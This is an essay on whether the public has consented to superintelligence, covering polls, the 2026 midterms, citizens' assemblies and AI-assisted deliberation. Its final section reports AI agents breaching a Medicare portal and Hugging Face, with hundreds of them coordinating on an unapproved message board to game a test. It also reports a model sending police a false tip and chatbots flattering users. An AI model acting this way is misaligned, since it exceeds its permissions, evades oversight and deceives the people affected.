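A company can escape one city's rules by moving its work, but it could not escape a ban that every country enforced. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence but does not specify who would enforce it. The ban would end only after there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

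"Buy-in" could mean something much weaker than consent. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, remembers people there saying things like "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise the public would be angry and stop the company from building it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, quotes him in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A good advertising campaign could produce that kind of acceptance, but acceptance does not make a decision legitimate.

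Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, objected to the Statement partly because he could not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Tegmark is right that people can demand a ban before its details are settled. But someone would eventually have to declare that the public had bought in, and they would need a way to measure that.

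One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. Probably few have, but people could opt out of most technologies.

### Whose agreement, and how much of it?

Along with the Statement, the institute released a survey that gives some idea of how hard it would be to get strong public buy-in. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, questioned 2,000 American adults online and published the results as *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm first described "superhuman AI", its term for superintelligence, and told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

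Thirty per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives this breakdown and discloses that the institute funds Transformer's publisher. Bryson Gillette classed only 16 per cent as "bought in", meaning they wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. It classed another 16 per cent as ambiguous.

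If scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, the 34 per cent's condition would be met. If all of them then approved, support would rise from 16 to 50 per cent. If everyone in the ambiguous group also approved, it would reach 66 per cent, just short of two-thirds. People might change their minds in either direction, but on these figures the choice between requiring a simple majority and a two-thirds majority could determine whether the ban ever ended.

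The Statement does not specify which country's public has to agree. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Opinion elsewhere may be quite different. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans. Pew asked about everyday AI rather than superintelligence, but the gap is still a good reason not to assume that the rest of the world shares American opinion.

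Many people might not want to make the decision themselves. When Bryson Gillette asked Americans who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, they ranked international scientific organisations and national regulators near the top, and AI companies fourth. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about half favoured scientific organisations of some kind. A public can delegate a decision to experts and still consent to the result, as a patient does when she lets her surgeon choose the technique. But somebody has to ask the public to delegate the decision, and answering a survey does not give anyone the authority to make it.

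### Three different findings of 64 per cent

In October 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans held this view. The poll asked a different question from the one behind the institute's 64 per cent a year earlier, so it does not confirm that result. A separate result in the institute's survey was also 64 per cent, the share of people who wanted an immediate pause.

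Two more polls from 2026 asked different questions. Bryson Gillette asked voters about companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about an off switch and published the answers in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Subject of the question | Result | Sample | Dates | Pollster or sponsor |
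|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once controllable and safe | 2,000 US adults | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour | Same survey | Same survey | Future of Life Institute |
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 86% in favour | 1,007 likely US voters | 10 to 11 June 2026 | AI Policy Institute |
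| The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | 2,140 US adults | 24 to 28 September 2026 | AP-NORC |
| Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed | 1,000 registered US voters | End of September 2026 | Bryson Gillette |

The drop from 64 to 58 per cent does not show that opposition to superintelligence fell in a year. The first figure includes people who would allow it once it was safe, and the second comes from registered voters answering a question about companies.

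CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is consistent with the 30 per cent who would never allow superhuman AI, because someone can want ordinary AI to develop more slowly and also want nobody to build a superintelligence.

People who think AI is moving too fast may also be thinking of dangers other than loss of human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job, and that he could imagine self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night (interview carried in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). A slower pace would give Theusch more years of work even if companies eventually built everything they planned. Someone who likes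 her chatbot might answer that the pace is "about right" and still be horrified by the idea of a machine that nobody could overrule.

One AP-NORC question was more directly about losing control of AI. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. That is unusually broad agreement for the United States in 2026. But Altman and Amodei also say they want people to stay in control. They disagree with their critics about how large a risk of losing control is worth taking, which the poll did not cover.

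### Wording, sponsors and knowledge

Offering people a "not sure" option can change a poll's result. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans about the speed of AI in February 2026, 16 per cent chose that option. Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent said the speed was about right and 2 per cent said it was too slow. In AP-NORC's figures, almost nobody is undecided.

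The share worried about speed was nearly the same in both polls, but 35 per cent chose one of the other two answers in AP-NORC's poll and only 21 per cent did in Pew's. Opinion may have shifted in the seven months between the polls, but the most likely explanation is that many people with no real view choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer. AP-NORC's 27 per cent therefore probably overstates how many Americans actively approve of the current pace.

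Sponsors influence polls partly by choosing the questions. Few people seem likely to oppose the off switch requirement in the AI Policy Institute's poll, because "off switch" suggests a simple safety device with no obvious drawback. Support would probably have been lower if the question had said that the requirement would delay new medicines by five years.

Sponsors also choose which results to advertise. Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5 per cent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. But about another 11 per cent wanted development through normal business processes, which fairly describes how OpenAI and Meta saw their own work. The remaining 84 per cent included people who gave ambiguous answers or were unsure. The majority that opposed superintelligence under the conditions of 2025 was closer to two-thirds.

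Polls by organisations that do not campaign on AI also find that the public is worried, so sponsorship alone cannot explain it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. Safety standards might help with both dangers, but people who mainly fear criminals using AI may not have formed an opinion about AI escaping human control.

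When a poll asks about one proposal at a time, some respondents will agree with almost any of them, which is a well-known weakness of such questions. Among people in the Future of Life Institute's survey who worked in AI or machine learning, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development. A larger share supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. The AI Policy Institute instead asked people to choose between policies, and mandatory safety standards won every time they were an option.

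It is unclear whether better-informed people are more opposed. Bryson Gillette tested respondents in 2025 with 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 79 per cent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those with low scores. High scorers were also keener on some benefits. For instance, 91 per cent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, compared with 68 per cent of low scorers.

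However, the test may have produced part of this pattern. Respondents scored points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown, and people already alarmed about AI would tend to get those questions right. People who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were unusually friendly to the industry, and 46 per cent of them supported unrestricted development. So whether an informed public would consent depends partly on whether knowledge is measured by a pollster's test or by people's own ratings.

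Opinions about a danger that people have not experienced may not last either. In a discussion in The Argument, a political magazine, the pollster Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives. Opinion can then move quickly. Voters in the magazine's poll opposed banning automation in most industries, and the exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. If the same happened with loss of control, many people would make up their minds only after an accident, when it might be too late.

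### Does using AI count as consent?

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Most of them chose to sign up, and people who were terrified of a company would presumably not ask its product for help with homework or relationship problems. Users also provide money and publicity that help OpenAI build its next model. If they all left, OpenAI would change its plans far more than it would in response to another opinion poll.

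But 1.2 billion is only about 15 per cent of the world's population. A user who accepts OpenAI's terms of service makes an agreement with the company about a product. She cannot accept a risk on behalf of a neighbour who has never used AI.

Even people who use AI do not seem to approve of how companies are developing it. In a survey in June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 63 per cent of heavy users thought there was too little regulation of AI, and only 6 per cent thought there was too much. Among people who did not use AI, 71 per cent thought there was too little. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

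Use and approval of AI can move in opposite directions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes an Ipsos poll in which 63 per cent said AI products made them nervous and the same share expected to use AI tools more in future.

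These people are not necessarily hypocrites. A student who gives up ChatGPT loses its benefits and barely reduces the risk to humanity, because OpenAI will train its next model with or without her $20 a month. She can sensibly keep using it and vote to restrict it, just as a commuter who drives through smog can vote for stricter exhaust limits. We can infer from her subscription that the product is worth the price to her, but almost nothing about how much risk she would accept if everyone could decide together.

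Theusch, the truck driver, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Someone who feels this way may still use AI every day, and a company would be wrong to treat that person's satisfaction with the product as consent.

### What Americans voted for in November 2026

An election is a better candidate for collective consent than a subscription, because its result binds the people who lose. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). President Trump had opposed slowing AI down, mainly because he feared China would gain an advantage.

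Some Democrats see the election result as an instruction to regulate AI. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that voters backed guardrails for AI (Trahan, 2026). The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the sitting governor after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI.

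Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, is more sceptical. He writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that this was not "the AI election" and that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates from both parties campaigned. But those candidates talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and a candidate could win on all of these issues without mentioning AI that escapes human control.

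AP-NORC's poll from September supports Hashim. It found that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither party. If people had voted on AI alone, the result would probably have been a near tie. Voters also had many other reasons to punish the Republicans. Casey Newton, a technology columnist, named high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption before AI, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

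A voter in Ohio who feared superintelligence but cared more about abortion or taxes had to choose one candidate to represent them on all of these issues. Austria's nuclear referendum had a milder form of this problem, because the question on the ballot was about the reactor.

The same difficulty undermines the claim that voters have already authorised the companies. The best evidence for that claim is the 2024 election, when Trump won and the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. But if that victory gave the companies permission, the Republican defeat in 2026 presumably took some of it away. Probably neither election settled the matter. The new Congress can pass one of the bills now before it, but Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*.

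Voters made a much more definite decision about data centres. The day after the election, Hashim counted more than 30 successful ballot measures to restrict them. According to Newsroom America's summary of Newton's column, at least 38 jurisdictions approved bans or restrictions. Voters were answering a specific question about something that would affect them, and they could say no. In *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, Hendrix (2026) reports that Annie Andrews, who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, promised in her victory speech that decisions about communities would be made "by the people who live in our communities".

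The measures were about data centres, though, not the models that companies train in them. Residents could have voted against a data centre because of the noise or electricity bills, or for one because the town needed the tax revenue, whatever they thought of superintelligence.

The votes may nevertheless slow frontier AI down. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion of American data centre capacity, according to Hashim. If so, local voters will have delayed a technology for the whole world, although nobody asked them about it. As collective consent, that is not much better than a company deciding to speed the technology up. The delay may also be brief, because companies can build elsewhere, perhaps even in space, as Newton adds.

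## What happens when citizens are informed and deliberate about AI

People who vote on a data centre or answer a poll about superintelligence may have given the issue little thought and heard only one side. Deliberative trials are designed to show what people would think if they had more time and better information. Companies, universities and governments have run several on AI, mostly about how AI products should behave rather than whether anyone should build more powerful ones.

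### How a deliberative trial works

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a trial in which people deliberated about chatbots (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and roughly 5,500 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited about 4,000 of them to deliberate and assigned the other 1,500 to a control group, which would answer the same questions twice without deliberating. 1,545 people took part in the deliberation, and 1,108 completed the control surveys.

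Participants spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals, such as whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations without telling them. They received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. They talked in small groups by video, and each group wrote questions for panels of experts with competing views. Then everyone answered the survey again.

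The control group matters because opinions can change without any deliberation. German participants, for instance, became less supportive of chatbots that seem as human as possible without the user knowing. Their average support fell by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but support in the German control group also fell by 0.5 points. The weekend of deliberation therefore accounts for only about 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

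### How much opinions moved

Chang and colleagues made the same comparison for the other proposals. Deliberation had a statistically significant effect on 11 proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. A result counted as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20, so about two of the 38 proposals would pass in each country even if deliberation had no effect. The American result is therefore weak evidence that deliberation changed anything.

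The changes that did occur mostly make sense. After deliberating, participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States cared more about whether users had agreed to chatbots using their past conversations. Their opposition to chatbots doing this without the user's knowledge rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points more than the control group's, and they became more willing to allow it if users knew and could delete their history.

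The Stanford researchers add that an unchanged opinion is also a result, because participants kept it after hearing the arguments against it. If the aim is to learn whether the public would consent to something after careful thought, a "no" that participants still give after a weekend of hearing counter-arguments is better evidence than the same "no" in an ordinary poll.

Participants also became slightly more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States, from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain, and by 4 to 5 points in Germany and Brazil. These figures only compare views before and after the forum, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. Many participants had also tried a chatbot for the first time (the share of Americans in the forum who had ever used one rose from 60 to 71 per cent), and a pleasant first experience may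 have persuaded them more than the discussions did.

Something similar happened at a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, described in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). EPFL, a public technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents for four days, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. But Meta develops AI and EPFL does research on it, so neither was a disinterested host. An EPFL professor gave the main introduction to the subject on the first day and spoke again on the second. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could not easily have noticed if an argument had been left out.

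Learning more does not always make people friendlier to a technology, as the recruited groups in GM Nation? showed.

It is unclear whether any of these changes lasted. Chang and colleagues surveyed participants only once after the weekend. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research showing that deliberation can have lasting effects, but those effects were on hostility between political opponents, not views about technology. Opinions about AI may be less durable, because the chatbots people discussed in 2023 are already obsolete.

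### How many people are enough?

Suppose that half a country's adults want to ban superintelligence, and an organiser picks a panel from them at random. In 95 per cent of such panels, the share who want a ban will be within a certain margin of the true share:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the true share and *n* is the number of people on the panel. With *p* at 0.5, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for a panel of 100 and about 3 for a panel of 1,000, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*. The size of the country hardly matters, so 1,000 people can represent India about as accurately as they can represent Belgium.

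Small panels are much less precise than large ones. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 trial on Colorado's law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. It included 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. With 52 people, the margin of error is about 14 points, so if 60 per cent of them supported a rule, support across the state could be from 46 to 74 per cent.

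Even these margins hold only if everyone who is invited accepts. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Only 734 people answered the questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew the 40 participants from these volunteers.

If 30 per cent of a population is seriously worried about AI, and 6 per cent of the worried people but only 2 per cent of everyone else accept an invitation to join a panel, worried people will make up 56 per cent of the volunteers. With 1,000 volunteers, the panel's estimate of the share of people who are worried would be 56 per cent, give or take 3 points, when the true figure is 30. Recruiting more people in the same way would shrink the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

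Organisers can correct for differences they measure. In Switzerland, 49 per cent of the volunteers had a degree, compared with 44 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire. A weighted draw reduced the share to 37.5 per cent in the final group. The organisers also balanced the group by age, sex and political leaning. They had asked about attitudes to AI but did not balance the group by them.

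German participants in the Meta forum also differed in their attitudes from the German control group. Before deliberation, the control group gave an average rating of 4.8 to letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, while the participants gave it 3.8. Everyone in both groups had said they were interested, so those who turned up were apparently more conservative on this question. Chang and colleagues nevertheless call the participants "highly representative".

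A random sample can also miss whole groups of people. A panel of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 1 per cent of the population. Meta chose four countries with many Meta users for its 2023 forum, so people in other countries, such as Malawi, had no chance of an invitation.

### The missing question

Meta and Stanford had already held a much larger forum in 2022, on bullying in virtual reality. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* puts attendance at nearly 6,500, while *Science and Technology*, a page from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, puts it at more than 6,300. According to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), the next two forums covered generative AI, which produces text or images, and the second of them dealt with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

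| Trial | Date | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford | 2022 | More than 6,300 in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality |
| Meta and Stanford | October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | How chatbots should treat users |
| Meta and Stanford | October 2024 | More than 1,000 in several countries | How AI agents should treat users |
| Stanford | October 2025 | 202 from across the US, 52 from Colorado | Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms |
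| Stanford and six companies | November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | How people should use AI agents |
| EPFL | November 2025 | 40 in French-speaking Switzerland | AI in general |

The six companies in the November 2025 forum were Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not among them. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to those if they could approve an agent's actions before it completed them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that over a thousand people in a separate international consultation were similarly wary of letting AI act independently.

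These answers suggest that people want to keep control over AI that works for them. An approval button can let a customer stop an agent from paying the wrong bill, but it would not help if a model escaped from the company training it. Participants who like approval buttons have not said whether a company should train a model that could escape.

The Swiss assembly chose its own issues and could have included loss of control. In the questionnaire beforehand, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The 40 participants nonetheless chose the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human and AI creations, and responsible use. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In the preamble, they called for limits on AI's capacity to make autonomous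 decisions, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", but none of the proposals includes a way to impose them.

The participants may have thought that a machine nobody could switch off was a less urgent problem than unemployment, or one that Switzerland could do little about. The briefings may also have influenced them. The opening presentation covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. Participants who heard little about how people might lose control of AI would have found it hard to write a proposal on the subject.

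Governments have also asked citizens broad questions. During its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens for three weekends to discuss what they wanted from AI in Europe. A European panel that finished in November 2026 considered technology among several subjects. The European Commission announced the result in *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, and AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) reports around 150 participants.

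As of early December 2026, no assembly of randomly selected citizens appears to have considered whether AI companies should slow down, or how large a risk of losing control of AI is worth taking. In September, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed such an assembly on the pace of AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026).

The question may suit ordinary citizens better than many that organisers have already put to them. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to judge how much risk a society is prepared to bear, because that judgement is mostly about values and does not require diagnosing a technical emergency. The nine residents of the Cambridge board handled a question of this kind in 1976. Such questions are harder with AI because the experts who would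 brief an assembly disagree so much about the size of the risk, though participants can at least hear the disagreement.

### Public input without deliberation

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write one. Participants proposed principles online and voted on one another's suggestions. They did not meet, question experts or discuss their disagreements, so the experiment was closer to a survey in which people can add questions than to a deliberative trial.

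*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic removed duplicates from the public's principles, slightly reworded them and trained a research model on them. According to Landemore, this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own constitution. But customers never used the research model, and Anthropic used only one of the public's principles, about respect for people with disabilities, to train a model it released. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, with help from Claude and a few outside experts.

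In its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, OpenAI instead paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes of ways to consult the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". OpenAI kept a smaller effort going, and in 2025 it revised some of its rules for model behaviour after surveying about 1,000 people. That is a modest outcome for a company that was already serving hundreds of millions of people.

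The largest consultation so far took place in 2025, when Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews were completed in one week, and no citizens' assembly could reach as many people or work in 70 languages. But each person talked to a machine alone and heard no opposing views from other people. Everyone interviewed had already chosen to use Claude, so people who avoid AI had no chance of taking part. The margin of error for a random sample of 81,000, about a third of a percentage point, is therefore meaningless here.

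Mass consultation is useful for discovering concerns a company has not thought of, because one user in Peru may mention a problem that 500 Americans would not. It is much less useful for measuring what the public wants, and it cannot show what people would conclude after arguing with someone who disagrees.

### Did anyone have to follow the result?

Ovadya and colleagues devised a scale for how much power an organisation gives to a democratic process. At level 0, the organisation decides alone. At level 1, the public informs the decision, but the organisation chooses when to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answer. At level 2, the public's decision takes effect unless the organisation vetoes or amends it under rules set in advance. At level 3, there is no veto. At level 4, the organisation also promises beforehand to hold a binding process whenever a certain event occurs, such as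 a plan to deploy a new model. At level 5, the public controls when and how these processes happen.

None of the trials on AI has clearly gone beyond level 1. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, presents the company's forums as a way of generating feedback. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the later forum as public consultation and includes no promise to follow the results. The Swiss proposals are meant to inform politicians and researchers, and the European panel's recommendations to inform the Commission.

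There is a reasonable argument against making citizens' recommendations binding yet. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could commit itself to a bad decision if the participants were poorly informed or unrepresentative. A government would be unwise to let 40 volunteers settle a country's AI policy, especially when a different 40 might have decided otherwise.

But level 1 lets the sponsor set the agenda, which probably helps explain why so many participants have discussed how chatbots should behave and so few have discussed whether to build the next model. A company can ask the public about its privacy settings without risking its business. If it asked whether to stop training frontier models, the public might say yes. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) writes that voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create incentives for public deliberation.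 She is associate director of the Stanford lab that runs many of these experiments, so she has no obvious reason to understate their value.

### AI as moderator and summariser

Deliberation is expensive. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues, partly because somebody has to moderate the discussions and read what everyone wrote. Software already does some of this work. Stanford's online platform manages the queue of speakers, encourages quiet people to talk and intervenes when someone is rude, which made it much easier to run small groups for 1,545 people in one weekend.

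Language models can also help people deliberate. In one experiment that Enríquez and colleagues cite, a model suggested better ways to phrase messages in political arguments, which improved the conversations without shifting people's views on policy. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a statement that a group might agree on, then revises it after members criticise the draft. People often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. An AI translator could also let Brazilians and Germans deliberate together, whereas Meta's forum had to separate participants by language.

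One ambitious idea is to let AI deliberate for people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind staff, tested this on 746 Americans. Participants had to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, and each tried three methods on different topics. In the first, they argued their own case in a group with AI agents; in the second, an agent interviewed them and argued on their behalf; in the third, they gave their views to a single AI that decided alone. They rated these methods 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10 on average. Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but none of the methods let them talk with other people.

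The same team ran about 6,000 deliberations among agents representing simulated people. Agents had more influence on the final budget if they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if they spoke later. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than agents built on any of the other four models. A citizen's influence could therefore depend on which company's model represented her, or on whether she knew to tell it to be less cooperative.

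Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also consider confidential information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. This would undermine informed consent. If an agent accepted a risk on a person's behalf after reading a secret safety report, that person could not know why it did so or whether she would have agreed.

AI summaries of public debate are harder to trust when the debate is about AI. Suppose OpenAI asked a million ChatGPT users whether it should train a more powerful model, and had ChatGPT summarise their answers. Even if the summary were fair, outsiders would have to trust a product of the company whose plans were in question. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that AI summaries under-represent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. If 5 per cent of users explained in detail how the model might escape, the summary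 could reduce their arguments to "some participants raised safety concerns".

A biased moderator could do as much harm as a biased summariser. Chatbots tend to flatter people by agreeing with them, and in experiments this made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also considered a chatbot biased when it disagreed with them but not when it agreed, so participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that an AI moderator was neutral. Landemore also cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 leading models, which found that some expressed more secular or individualist values than any society on Earth.

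She suggests having several models write a summary together, because their disagreements might leave a record that outsiders could check. This would help if the models had different faults, but a few companies that share an interest in avoiding strict limits would still control all of them. It would be safer to also publish the original contributions, with names removed, so that critics could write their own summaries and compare them.

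The rules for choosing which contributions people see are also unsettled. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, finds virtually no research on which algorithms deliberation platforms should use. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, worry that too much automation would remove the friction that makes assemblies valuable and leave people less able to take part in democratic life.

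The Swiss assembly did not use AI. On the last day, the organisers edited the proposals on a large screen while the participants watched and corrected them. The 40 participants needed four days to agree on 20 proposals, and this method would be far too slow for a million people. But a national assembly on whether to risk superintelligence could use software to translate and manage the queue of speakers, and still let its members write the verdict themselves.

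## Who has decided so far, and what the public was told

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not find out until September. If a citizens' assembly had met in August to judge the risk of losing control of AI, it would have lacked this important evidence. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

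Information is the first part of the three-part standard for a public decision, because people cannot weigh a danger they have not heard about. In 2026, the public sometimes waited months to hear about such dangers.

### Three incidents and their dates

The largest incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Many of them attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, although nobody had asked them to. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

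In the same month, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions Claude took during tests and internal use.

| Incident | When it happened | When the authorities learned | When the public learned |
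|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | June | September | Between September and November |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Mainly 7 to 13 July | Unclear | 21 July |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | About two months later | 9 October |

The public learned of the Hugging Face incident fairly quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* dates OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July, eight days after the main attack ended. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

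The Medicare delay lasted at least two months, so OpenAI must have been slow to notice that its agent had entered a government system, slow to tell the government, or both. If it was slow to notice, its monitoring was too weak to support a promise that people would stay in control. If it was slow to tell the government, the public should not rely on it to volunteer bad news.

The Philadelphia police had the false tip from the start, but it was marked as spam, and they did not know an AI had written it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

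A company also cannot disclose incidents it has not found. After OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, which it disclosed on 30 July. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might not have looked so soon.

### Before anyone released anything

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI had not released. A law requiring public consent only for release would not have prevented the attack. Hugging Face was not a customer and had not agreed to take part in a test.

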